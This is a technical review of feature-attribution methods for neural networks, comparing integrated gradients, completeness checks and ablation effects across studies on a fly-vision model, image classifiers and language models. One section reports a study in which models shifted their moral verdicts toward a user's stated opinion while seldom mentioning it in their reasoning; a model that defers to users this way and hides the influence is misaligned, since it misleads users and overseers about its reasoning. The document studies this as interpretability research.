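Weiss Haddad and colleagues responded to the weakness of completeness by asking for more of it. In their method, Soft Local Completeness, the scores of any visible part of an image should sum to the model's response to that part alone. They cover random patches with black, run the model on each masked image, and subtract its output for a fully black one. Writing $r(m)$ for the response when only the pixels in $m$ are visible, and $|m|$ for their number, they choose scores $a_i$ that minimise

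$$\frac{1}{2|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \frac{1}{|m|}\Big(r(m) - \sum_{i \in m} a_i\Big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of masks, plus penalties that favour smooth maps with few high scores. The fitting takes 500 steps and needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

Interactions between features usually make a perfect fit impossible, so the completeness is called "soft". The method distinguishes the "and" from the "or". With one mask for each non-empty set of visible features and no penalties, it gives each feature 1/4 for the "and" and 3/4 for the "or", so the scores no longer sum to the output difference of 1. For the additive average of two features, it gives the usual 1/2 each.

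Weiss Haddad and colleagues evaluated the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, mainly with tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores and record the model's output. Like the fitting, these tests use the model's responses to partly visible images, which gives the method an advantage over methods that were not fitted to masked images. This doesn't guarantee success, because the fitting uses random patches and the tests use ordered pixels.

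One version also tracks the difference between the insertion and deletion scores for each image during fitting, keeps the map with the best difference, and then reports that same difference as a result. The table compares this version with the one that doesn't select maps this way.

| Test and network | With selection | Without selection | Best rival | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
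| Insertion minus deletion, DenseNet-201 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 46.7 | 32.9 |
| FunnyBirds, ResNet-50 | – | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Overlap with the marked object, ResNet-50 | – | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Selection accounts for about half of the lead over the best rival in the first row, but the version without selection still beat every rival on six of the eight measures for that network.

The other two tests are less similar to the procedure used to fit the method. FunnyBirds is a set of bird images in which researchers can remove whole body parts, and the models encounter such changes during training. The method's lead on FunnyBirds was smaller for ResNet-50 and almost vanished for a vision transformer, at 0.88 against 0.87. The method fell behind on the other test, which measures overlap with the object that people had marked. Weiss Haddad and colleagues rightly note that a model may use only part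 of an object, so this overlap is weak evidence of what the model relied on. FunnyBirds therefore provides the best evidence for the method, and it supports a smaller advantage than the main results do.

*DeepFaith* (2025) raises a similar question. Shanklin and colleagues describe it as a framework that combines ten attribution tests to train an explainer, and its evaluation also uses ten tests. To the extent that the two sets overlap, high scores show only that the training succeeded, and other tests are needed to judge whether the explanations are good.

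### The identity as an error check

Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This check can't show whether the total is divided correctly among the features, but it can catch mistakes in the computation. The total will usually be wrong if the program computes attributions for the wrong label, uses a different baseline from the one it reports, or takes too few steps when approximating the integral.

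The check can also reveal that a formula doesn't suit a network. DeepLIFT is a faster method designed to satisfy completeness. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates integrated gradients well in many networks, but not in those that multiply signals together. Their example is the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, the output difference is 1, but their version of DeepLIFT gives 1 to each feature, for a total of 2. In their experiments, it also failed to give meaningful results for recurrent networks with such multiplications.

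When a layer's conductances don't sum to the output difference, the gap can show how much of that difference bypasses the layer. For example, if the conductances sum to 0.7 when the output difference is 1, and using more integration steps doesn't change this, then connections that bypass the layer carry the other 0.3.

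## Whether attributions predict ablation effects in the same model

Attributions must match ablation effects in an additive model, but most networks contain interactions, so the two can differ. *FlyHack* tested whether they match in flyvis, a network that imitates the fruit fly's visual system and is small enough for researchers to ablate every connection in turn. Flyvis has about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types, and it estimates how patterns move across the fly's field of view. Each of its 604 connections, as the study defines them, is a single number that scales all the contacts from one cell type to another.

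The study measured two behaviours in ten trained versions of flyvis. The first is the amount of motion the network signals in the true direction in response to a moving striped pattern. Swapping light and dark in the stripes at every step makes the network signal motion in the opposite direction, and the second behaviour is the amount of this reversed motion. For each of the 604 connections, the study replaced the signal it carries, left the others unchanged, and recorded the drop in each behaviour as a fraction of its normal size.

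### Three ways to remove a connection

The effect of removing a connection depends on what replaces its signal. *FlyHack* compares three replacements.

- Zero: the connection carries nothing.
- Held-out mean: the connection carries its average signal from six other films, in which the patterns move in other directions.
- Counterfactual: the connection carries, frame by frame, the signal it had during the film for the other behaviour.

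Suppose a connection carries a signal of 10 during the test film and 9 on average in the other films. Replacing the signal with zero removes 10, while replacing it with the held-out mean removes only 1. A strong but steady connection can therefore matter a great deal under zero replacement but very little under held-out-mean replacement.

The study rejected a fourth option, the connection's average signal during the test film, because that average contains information about the film. A search using this replacement found 16 small sets of connections that seemed to reproduce the network's responses, but 13 of them had no route from the light-sensitive cells to the output.

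*FlyHack* computed attributions for each replacement with two methods. The first, integrated gradients, moved all 604 connections together in 20 steps. For zero replacement, it raised their strengths from zero to the trained values. For the other two replacements, it also faded out the replacement signals as the strengths rose. The second method, first-order edge attribution patching, takes one slope in the intact network and multiplies it by the change the replacement makes. This is the older slope-times-value method applied to connections, and it has no completeness guarantee.

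The table gives the rank correlation between attributions and measured effects, averaged over the ten models. The correlation is 1 if the connections have the same order under both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Replacement in the attributions | Replacement in the ablations | Integrated gradients, first / second behaviour | Edge attribution patching, first / second behaviour |
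|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.777 / 0.614 | 0.900 / 0.886 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 / 0.007 | 0.190 / 0.062 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 / 0.385 | 0.884 / 0.860 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.218 / −0.061 | 0.279 / −0.033 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 / 0.118 | 0.813 / 0.762 |

Both methods did badly when the attributions were based on one replacement value and the ablations used another. The zero-based integrated gradients scores reached 0.777 against zero ablations, but a researcher who tested them only against held-out-mean ablations would have concluded that integrated gradients hardly works.

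The mismatch did much less harm to the search for the most important connections. In every row, a randomly chosen connection from the true top 20 had at least a 91% chance of outranking a randomly chosen one from the rest, whereas the authors had predicted at most 75% for the second behaviour in most models. But even the best combination, edge attribution patching matched to the held-out mean, found only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20, and integrated gradients found about 10.

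### An accurate total with moderate correlations

For the held-out mean, the integrated gradients scores missed the correct total by a median of 0.00555, or about half a percent of the behaviour's normal size. Yet their rank correlations with the measured effects were only 0.565 and 0.385. Noise in the measurements can't explain this, because repeated measurements of the same effects correlated at 0.98 or more. The numerical integration was accurate enough, but the attributions measured something different from the ablations.

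Each ablation changes one connection and leaves the other 603 intact, whereas integrated gradients averages slopes over networks in which all 604 are partly replaced. Integrating along a separate path for each connection, with the others intact, would reproduce the ablation effects but take far more computation than running the ablations.

The method without completeness can predict ablation effects better, as a small example shows. Let $F = 0.6x_1 + x_2x_3$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, so the output difference is 1.6.

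| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Slope at the input times change | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The integrated gradients attributions sum to the right total but rank $x_1$ first, whereas ablation ranks it last. The slope at the input predicts every ablation effect exactly, as it does for any function that is a straight line in each feature while the others stay fixed. But on the saturating function from the first section, the slope misses the ablation effect entirely. The success of edge attribution patching suggests that flyvis responds almost linearly to changes in most single connections, though *FlyHack* doesn't test this directly.

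The results come from one architecture, using the ten of its 50 released versions that ranked best on an error figure supplied with the release. In six of the ten, the second behaviour was about 2% of the size of the first or less, which makes effects expressed as a fraction of it unstable. The held-out films showed the same kinds of striped pattern as the test films, so a different set of films might give a different average signal. For attributions to whole cell types instead of connections, the rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.60.

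### Edits inside a language model

The language-model evidence is more favourable to integrated gradients, but it covers a smaller selection of features. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how a user's opinion influences a model's reasoning. It gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, real-life stories whose writers may have behaved badly, and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong. This lowered the accuracy of the final answers from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek, though the models seldom mentioned the user's opinion in their reasoning.

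Two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance, which makes it hard to see what the suggestion changed. Im and colleagues therefore kept the text of each answer fixed and compared the model's probabilities for every next word with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to add a vector, called an edit, to the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word). The edits bring the probabilities under one prompt closer to those under the other. For DeepSeek, they reduced the difference by 47.8%.

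The researchers used integrated gradients with 16 steps to divide this improvement among the edits, with no edits as the baseline. To test the attributions, they removed one edit at a time and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. Both methods used the same output and baseline. The researchers computed a separate rank correlation for each answer, so a correct total could not by itself raise the correlation between attributions and ablation effects.

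The test covered ten edits per answer: the five with the largest attributions and five chosen at random from the rest. The reported correlations between attributions and ablation effects are medians.

| Predictor | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The second row controls for edit size, since larger edits tend to have larger effects regardless of how the model processes them. Integrated gradients predicted the effects better than edit size alone, though only modestly so for DeepSeek.

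RelP is a faster method that changes the rules for passing slopes backwards through the network. Its low correlations are less informative because it computed its slopes with no edits in place, while each ablation removed one edit and kept all the others. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary slope with all the edits in place, which would be the closest equivalent of the method that did best in flyvis.

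Im and colleagues also tested every token in ten answers per model and found lower correlations. They suspect that most tokens have attributions near zero, so noise largely determines their order. The choice of edits in the main test raises the correlation, because it mixes very large attributions with ordinary ones. For example, if each ablation effect equals the attribution plus independent noise, and the correlation over all tokens is 0.4, the correlation would be 0.66 in a group whose attributions have four times the variance, even though the attributions are no more accurate. The medians of 0.58 and 0.68 therefore suggest that integrated gradients can distinguish influential edits from ordinary ones, but not that it can rank all the tokens in an answer.

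The edits are not part of the original model, so the researchers ran a further test without them. Many of the highest attributions fell on the question and on tokens with little meaning, such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation. The researchers replaced the original model's activity at these positions under one prompt with its activity under the other. This closed 16.2% of the gap for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as replacing activity at the same number of random tokens.

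### When single ablations miss an important part

All these tests treat the effect of a single ablation as the right answer. But a network can compensate for the loss of one component, which researchers call *self-repair*. The component then looks unimportant even if the network was using it. The "or" function described earlier behaves this way.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), Edin, Christensen and colleagues identify a form of self-repair in attention, the mechanism by which a language model gathers information from other positions in a text. The model computes a score for each position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, so if one score falls, the other weights rise. When two heavily weighted positions hold the same information, lowering one score moves its weight to the other, and the output hardly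 changes.

The slope has the same blind spot. Let $s_j$ be the weight of position $j$, $a_j$ its score, and $g_j$ the slope of the output $z$ with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

A term in the sum is small if position $k$ has little weight or if positions $j$ and $k$ affect the output equally. If all the heavily weighted positions affect the output equally, the whole sum is close to zero, even if that effect is large.

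For example, suppose three positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0, and their scores are 5, 5 and 0. The first two get almost all the weight, so the output is 0.997. With a baseline score of 0 for every position, the weights are equal and the output is 0.667. Resetting both high scores therefore lowers the output by 0.330.

| | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect, one at a time | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
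| Slope at the input times change | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.330 |

Judged by single ablations or by slopes, neither score matters much, but this is misleading about the pair. The integrated gradients attributions differ from the ablation effects by a factor of 50, but they better describe what the two scores do together. Completeness guarantees that their total is right, so this isn't independent evidence for the method. A test against single ablations would count the difference as an error.

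Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in seven language models and found them in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect in these cases than the sum of their separate effects. The high correlations for edge attribution patching in flyvis therefore show that it predicts single ablations well, but a connection with a low score may still be important, because the slope and the ablation could both underestimate its importance.

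A method that better predicts the effects of single ablations can do worse when many components are removed at once. *FlyHack* kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and counted how many the network needed to reproduce most of its motion responses. The median was 320 when the connections were ranked by integrated gradients, with a range from 80 to all 604, and also 320 when they were ranked by their measured single-ablation effects. With edge attribution patching, which predicted single ablations better than integrated gradients did, the median was all 604.

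Language models show the same reversal. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps a model's highest-ranked connections and replaces the others with their activity on a contrasting input. It then scores how well the model still does its task, over a range of numbers of connections kept. Edin and colleagues report that edge attribution patching averaged 0.93, while IG-inputs, a version that averages slopes along a path, averaged 1.56. IG-inputs scores need not sum to the output difference, so the method's lead is evidence for averaging slopes along a path but not for completeness.

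The benchmark also includes results for ranking connections by their measured single-ablation effects, which are slow to obtain, on three combinations of model and task. These rankings scored higher than IG-inputs on one combination (2.30 to 1.85) and lower on the other two (1.21 to 1.63 and 0.85 to 1.16). So even exact single-ablation effects are not always the best guide to which connections a model needs.

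Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes how slopes pass backwards through the network. In the backward pass, it flattens the attention weights so that positions with different information count for more and the slope no longer vanishes. It also treats the rescaling in normalization layers as fixed. Where two signals that depend on the same input multiply each other, it halves the slope to correct double counting. For example, if $A = (4x)(5x)$ and $x = 3$, setting $x$ to zero lowers $A$ by 180, but the slope times 3 is 360. Halving the slope gives 180. Integrated gradients also gives 180 here, without any correction, because only one feature changes.

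GIM averaged 2.13 on the benchmark, well ahead of both alternatives. But the GIM paper doesn't claim that the joint effect is always the one to estimate. If an intervention would change only one attention score, the effect to estimate is that score's separate effect, which GIM will overstate.

### Matching the test to the question

A researcher therefore has to decide which effect the attributions should predict before testing them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every set of attributions state five things:

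- the number it explains, such as a word's probability or the raw score (logit) behind it
- what stays fixed
- which output it concerns, such as one word or a whole answer
- how the model generates that output
- which features can receive attributions.

These choices matter because a language model's output becomes part of its input. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" help the model predict that an adjective comes next, but "black" in the prompt determines which adjective. If all the earlier words can receive attributions, the French ones may get most of the total. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from this that the prompt was unimportant.

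Nguyen used 120 factual questions to measure how integrated gradients rankings change with the words given attributions and the number being explained. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attributions by absolute size, compared with 25% for the question. When Nguyen held those earlier words fixed and attributed only to the prompt, the new ranking of the prompt's words correlated at just 0.63 with the original one. Rankings for a word's probability and for its logarithm correlated at 0.47, even though either number can be calculated from the other.

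Nguyen derives a rule for testing from this. A test should change only the features that could receive attributions, keep fixed whatever was fixed when the attributions were calculated, and measure the number that was attributed. For a whole answer, the test should change the prompt and recalculate the probability of the original answer, because generating a new answer would test something else. Im and colleagues' experiment follows this rule, since it removes the edits that received attributions and measures the improvement that was attributed to them.

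Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, show what can happen when a test measures a different output from the one the attributions explain. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the internal features of GPT-2 Small whether a film review was positive, and used integrated gradients and other methods to explain a probe's output. But the test increased a feature's activity in the language model and measured how much this shifted the model's preference towards "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For 116 features and a non-linear probe, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.278 with the size of these effects and −0.046 with their direction. Integrated gradients, SHAP and slope times change agreed much better with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80.

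Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test because they wanted to know whether the attributions reveal anything about the language model. Their results show that agreement between methods is poor evidence of accuracy, but provide much less evidence about whether integrated gradients explains the probe. Because their probe is linear, integrated gradients must give the exact change in the probe's output when a feature is reset to the baseline, yet its correlations with the effects in the language model were only 0.256 for size and −0.054 for direction.

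Chance differences between the test and baseline reviews probably explain why the attributions failed to predict the direction of the effects. In a linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the test reviews and in the baseline reviews. Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so this difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. Increasing a feature's activity, however, moves the probe's output in the direction of the feature's weight. The weights alone correlated at 0.410 with the direction of the effects in the language model.

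*DifFRACT* (2026) also separates these questions for an image generator. It takes its attributions from a simplified replacement for the generator and uses a conservation check to confirm that they are consistent within that replacement. Attributions that pass the check might still predict the wrong effects in the original generator, so *DifFRACT* runs its ablations there.

Nguyen also tested whether the completeness gap indicates how useful a ranking is. The model sends each word through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The choice of experts can change suddenly along the path, which breaks the continuity that completeness requires. The median gap was 56% of the output difference with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 17% at 200 steps.

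Despite these gaps, the attributions were useful for finding influential words. Removing words in order of their attributions beat random orders for 91% of the outputs, and restoring them in that order did so for 78%. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with the advantage over random orders, at −0.26 and −0.22. Beating a random order is a weak test, and the answers were limited to 16 tokens. Still, rejecting every ranking with a large gap would have discarded many that passed the test.

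## Predicting one model's ablation effects from another model's attributions

Integrated gradients requires a model's gradients, which companies that sell access to large language models usually keep private. At best, users get the probabilities of a few likely next words. They can measure ablation effects by deleting a sentence from a prompt and seeing how those probabilities change, but they can't compute integrated gradients attributions. A researcher might therefore compute attributions in an open model, A, and test whether they predict ablation effects in the closed model, B.

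Completeness makes A's attributions sum to A's output difference, but it doesn't guarantee that they predict ablation effects in B. Suppose A computes $3x_1 + x_2$ and B computes $x_1 + 3x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Both outputs rise from 0 to 4. Integrated gradients gives attributions of 3 and 1 in A, which must equal A's ablation effects because A is additive. The ablation effects in B are 1 and 3, so A's attributions rank B's features in the wrong order even though both models have the same output difference.

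The guarantee holds again if B computes the same function as A. Sarpong and Commey derive implementation invariance for integrated gradients, which means two such networks have the same attributions. They also have the same ablation effects, so the comparison is as circular as testing A's attributions against A's own ablation effects. A lightly fine-tuned copy of A comes close to this case.

For any two models A and B, a feature that equals its baseline value has an attribution of zero in A and an ablation effect of zero in B. Black pixels with a black baseline can therefore inflate a cross-model correlation too.

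### How far eleven models agree

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares one language model's ablation effects with another's to measure how similar the models are in which parts of a prompt affect their outputs. The paper calls these effects "attributions", but it measures them by deleting text. It does not mention integrated gradients, completeness or circularity, so its results bear on integrated gradients only by inference. The results do show how well any description of one model could be expected to carry over to another.

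The main experiment used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. Each prompt contains instructions, a passage and a question. The researchers split the prompts into 27,516 segments, mostly single sentences, and deleted one segment at a time. They summarised a model's answer to prompt $x$ by its log-odds,

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}),$$

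which are positive if the model favours "true". A segment's ablation effect is $\ell(x)$ minus the log-odds without that segment.

They ran this on four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which makes 55 pairs. For five of the models they also recorded internal activity. The last layer of such a model produces a vector $z$, and the log-odds are the product $z \cdot v$ with a fixed direction $v$ that separates "true" from "false". Deleting a segment changes $z$ by some $\Delta z$, so the ablation effect is

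$$\Delta\ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v).$$

The *magnitude* $\|\Delta z\|$ measures how far the deletion moves the vector, and the *alignment* $\cos(\Delta z, v)$ measures how much of that movement points towards or away from "true". Within one model, the effect always equals the product of these two factors and the constant $\|v\|$. Predicting a model's ablation effects from its own product would therefore succeed in every network, just as complete attributions always sum to the output difference. Using one model's factors to predict another model's effects can fail.

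The table gives the median squared correlation, $r^2$, for each measure. An $r^2$ of 0.451 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67.

| Signal in one model | Signal in the other | Pairs | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Log-odds | All | 0.718 |
| Ablation effect | Ablation effect | All | 0.451 |
| Average attention to the segment | The same | Open models | 0.904 |
| Magnitude | Magnitude | Open models | 0.843 |
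| Alignment | Alignment | Open models | 0.201 |
| Average attention | Ablation effect | Open to any | 0.002 |
| Magnitude | Size of the ablation effect | Open to any | 0.108 |
| Alignment | Ablation effect | Open to any | 0.257 |

In all 55 pairs, the models agreed more closely on predictions than on ablation effects. Agreement on effects ranged from 0.031 to 0.826, and was highest between two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. On other benchmarks, predictions agreed more closely in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven settings.

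The models agreed less on the effects of smaller deletions. Their median agreement fell to 0.168 when the researchers deleted single words from BoolQ prompts. Measurement noise doesn't explain the fall, because agreement fell just as much between the open models, which give identical results on every run. In another experiment, on 400 logic problems, the researchers replaced the instructions instead of deleting text. Agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was 0.840 on their predictions, but only 0.095 on how the new instructions changed those predictions.

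The figures for closed models depend on how missing data is handled. These models returned only their 19 most likely next words, which sometimes left out "true" or "false". Chlenski and colleagues dropped these cases, which removed about a quarter of the segments for pairs involving GPT-4.1, mainly those where a model was most confident. Filling the gaps with an extreme value instead would lower the median agreement between open and closed models from 0.404 to 0.165. They regard that drop as an artefact, since the filled-in values would outweigh the measured ones. Pairs of open models have no gaps and their agreement is 0.399, which supports this view.

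### Why attention and magnitude predict so little

Chlenski and colleagues argue that the signals that require access to a model's internals agree well between models but predict ablation effects poorly, which they call an "access–validity inversion." Their appendices suggest a weaker conclusion.

Attention scores are never negative, while ablation effects can have either sign. A score that tracked the size of every effect perfectly would have no correlation with the signed effects if positive and negative ones were equally common. The correlation of 0.002 is therefore partly a result of comparing unsigned scores with signed effects. With the signs ignored, average attention in one model had a correlation of 0.199 with the size of another model's effects. Part of that comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effects, but the correlation was still 0.136 for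 passage sentences alone.

Deleting an instruction moves the internal vector a long way in every model but hardly changes the answer, which raises the agreement between models on magnitude and lowers the correlation between magnitude and effects. When the researchers shuffled magnitudes among segments of the same kind and position, the agreement fell from 0.843 to 0.681. Within passages, the agreement was 0.599, and the correlation between magnitude in one model and the size of another's effects was 0.425, far higher than the 0.108 over all segments.

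Low agreement on alignment also matters less than it seems. For passage sentences, open models agreed on alignment at only 0.137 but on ablation effects at 0.394. Alignment doesn't depend on how far a sentence moves the vector, and when a sentence barely moves it, the direction may be close to arbitrary. The ablation effect multiplies alignment by magnitude, so it gives such sentences little weight.

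### Agreement inherited from shared totals

Although no identity relates A's attributions to B's effects, completeness can raise the correlation between them. If the two models tend to have large output differences on the same prompts, A's attributions will be larger on average on those prompts, and B's effects may be too. If they are, pooling the prompts produces a correlation even if A's attributions don't predict which features matter in B.

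To see how large this can be, suppose each prompt has $n$ features and models A and B have output differences $T_A$ and $T_B$. Let the shares of feature $i$ be

$$a_i = \frac{T_A}{n} + u_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{T_B}{n} + w_i .$$

The noise terms $u_i$ sum to zero within each prompt, as do the $w_i$, so both sets of shares are complete. The noise in one model is independent of the noise in the other. Let $T_A/n$, $T_B/n$ and the noise all have the same variance $s^2$, and let the totals correlate at 0.9. Only the totals contribute to the covariance, so

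$$\mathrm{corr}(a_i, b_i) = \frac{0.9\,s^2}{s^2 + s^2} = 0.45 .$$

Within any one prompt the totals are constants and the noise is unrelated, so the correlation is zero. The pooled 0.45 would look like a moderate success for attributions that can't rank a single prompt's features. (It corresponds to an $r^2$ of 0.20 and has nothing to do with the median of 0.451 above.)

Assuming equal variances favors a large inherited correlation. In general, if the same fraction of the variance in the shares lies between prompts in both models, the inherited correlation is that fraction times the correlation between the totals. If the shares within each model vary independently, the fraction is $1/n$. BoolQ prompts have about eight segments, so with totals correlated at 0.9, the inherited correlation would be only 0.11.

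The calculation also assumes that B's effects are complete, meaning that they sum to $T_B$, but measured ablation effects need not be. They are complete if B is additive, but if B works like the "or" of two features, the effects are zero however large $T_B$ is.

Two checks can detect this kind of inheritance. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores would reduce the 0.45 to zero, while the shuffling diagnostic described earlier would leave it intact. Chlenski and colleagues ran both checks on BoolQ. Subtracting the averages raised the median $r^2$ from 0.451 to 0.473, and shuffling within prompts reduced it to 0.025. Differences between prompts therefore explain almost none of the agreement they found. But they compared ablation effects in both models. Complete attributions are more strongly tied to the total, so a study that uses integrated gradients would need to repeat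 the checks.

One likely reason for two models' totals to correlate is that the models agree on the answers. With a neutral baseline, the output difference is positive in both models when both answer "true" and negative when both answer "false". Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and each model's log-odds are 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, plus noise with variance 1 that is independent between the models. The two models' log-odds then have an $r^2$ of 0.64 over all prompts, but zero within the true statements or within the false ones.

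Chlenski and colleagues split the BoolQ prompts by correct answer to see how much this matters.

| Prompts | Log-odds | Ablation effects | Pairs that agree better on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

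Splitting the prompts by answer sharply reduces the models' agreement on predictions but hardly changes their agreement on ablation effects. An effect is a difference between two log-odds for nearly the same prompt, so a constant that a model adds to all "true" prompts cancels out. Much of the apparent gap between agreeing on the answer and agreeing on the reasons therefore came from mixing the two kinds of prompt. The website of the machine-learning conference ICML has what seems to be an earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity*, which reports the gap without this qualification.

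The last two rows don't show that models agree more about reasons than about answers. Selecting prompts that both models answer correctly also removes the prompts with log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. Overall agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a stand-in for a closed model, because pairs that agreed better on predictions also tended to agree better on ablation effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

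The split by answer does reveal another source of agreement that has little to do with a passage's content. Deleting the question moves most models away from whatever answer they gave. When the researchers shuffled effects among segments that matched in kind, position, correct answer and both models' answers, 0.175 of the 0.451 remained. For passage sentences, the same shuffle left 0.017 of 0.404, so the passage figure is the better measure of whether models respond to the same evidence.

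### Reading a low score

If model A's attributions correlate with model B's ablation effects at only 0.3, the attributions may describe A badly, or they may describe A well while B works differently. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Models with the same architecture and training data can still differ. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. They ranked features using integrated gradients and three other methods. Two networks with similar accuracy could have quite different top features even when they gave the same answer to the same input. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement.

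Apicella and colleagues warn that low agreement doesn't prove that two networks compute their answers differently. They compared the networks' attributions with each other, so an unreliable attribution method could also have produced the disagreement. Measured ablation effects can also vary between similar networks. In *FlyHack*, silencing the same eight cell types disrupted most of the tested motion responses in 40 of 50 networks with identical wiring, but not in the other ten.

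Noise in B's measured ablation effects limits how well A's attributions can predict them. If two runs of the same ablations in B correlate at $\rho_B$, and the runs differ only by independent noise, then a fraction $\rho_B$ of the variance in the measured effects is reproducible. A predictor computed from A alone can therefore have an $r^2$ of at most $\rho_B$ with one run. If the scores from A are also noisy, and correlate at $\rho_A$ between runs, the limit is $\rho_A\rho_B$.

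Chlenski and colleagues repeated every BoolQ ablation five times. The effects correlated between runs at 0.953 for GPT-4o, 0.958 for GPT-4.1 and at least 0.996 for all the other models. Noise therefore limits how well two models can agree, and the lowest limit for any pair was $0.953 \times 0.958 = 0.913$. Dividing each pair's agreement by its limit raised the median agreement only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

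Closed models can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeats, but its ablation effects correlated at only 0.925 with those measured about two months earlier. A study that measures B's reliability in a single day but its effects months apart would set the limit too high.

The agreement between the two models' ablation effects is a more informative reference. Write $r_{aA}$ for the correlation of A's attributions with A's effects, $r_{AB}$ for the correlation between the two models' effects, and $r_{aB}$ for the cross-model score. If the errors in A's attributions are unrelated to how B differs from A, the expected score is the product $r_{aA}\,r_{AB}$. Without that assumption, the score can lie anywhere in the range

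$$r_{aA}\,r_{AB} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{aA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)} .$$

| Attributions and effects in A | Effects in A and B | Expected score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.19 to 1.00 |

The middle rows have the same expected score, but in one the attributions predict A's ablation effects well and the models differ, while in the other the models hardly differ and the attributions predict poorly. A researcher can tell these cases apart by measuring ablation effects in both models on a sample of prompts, which is possible even if B is closed. The last row uses the median agreement from BoolQ. A score of 0.40 there would add no evidence against the attributions beyond that from the same-model test.

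Because the ranges are wide, a good cross-model score also doesn't prove that the attributions predict A's own effects. If A is the "or" function and B is the average of the two features, A's attributions are 1/2 each and match B's ablation effects exactly, but A's own ablation effects are both zero.

The agreement between two models' ablation effects varies a great deal between tasks, so researchers have to measure it on the prompts they study. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tried to save computation by measuring ablation effects in small models instead of large ones. They deleted sentences from the background text for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The effects in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters correlated with those in the 70-billion-parameter model at 0.88 and 0.94, or an $r^2$ of 0.77 and 0.88.

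On BoolQ, the 8-billion-parameter Llama agreed with three larger Llama models at a median $r^2$ of only 0.450, so belonging to the same family doesn't explain the higher figures. The two studies measured different things. *AttriBoT* recorded the probability of a fixed answer that the large model had written, and HotpotQA's text includes whole paragraphs irrelevant to the question. If both models respond to a few decisive sentences among many irrelevant ones, the correlation can be high. A cross-model score of 0.6 would be low on HotpotQA but close to the highest one could expect on BoolQ.

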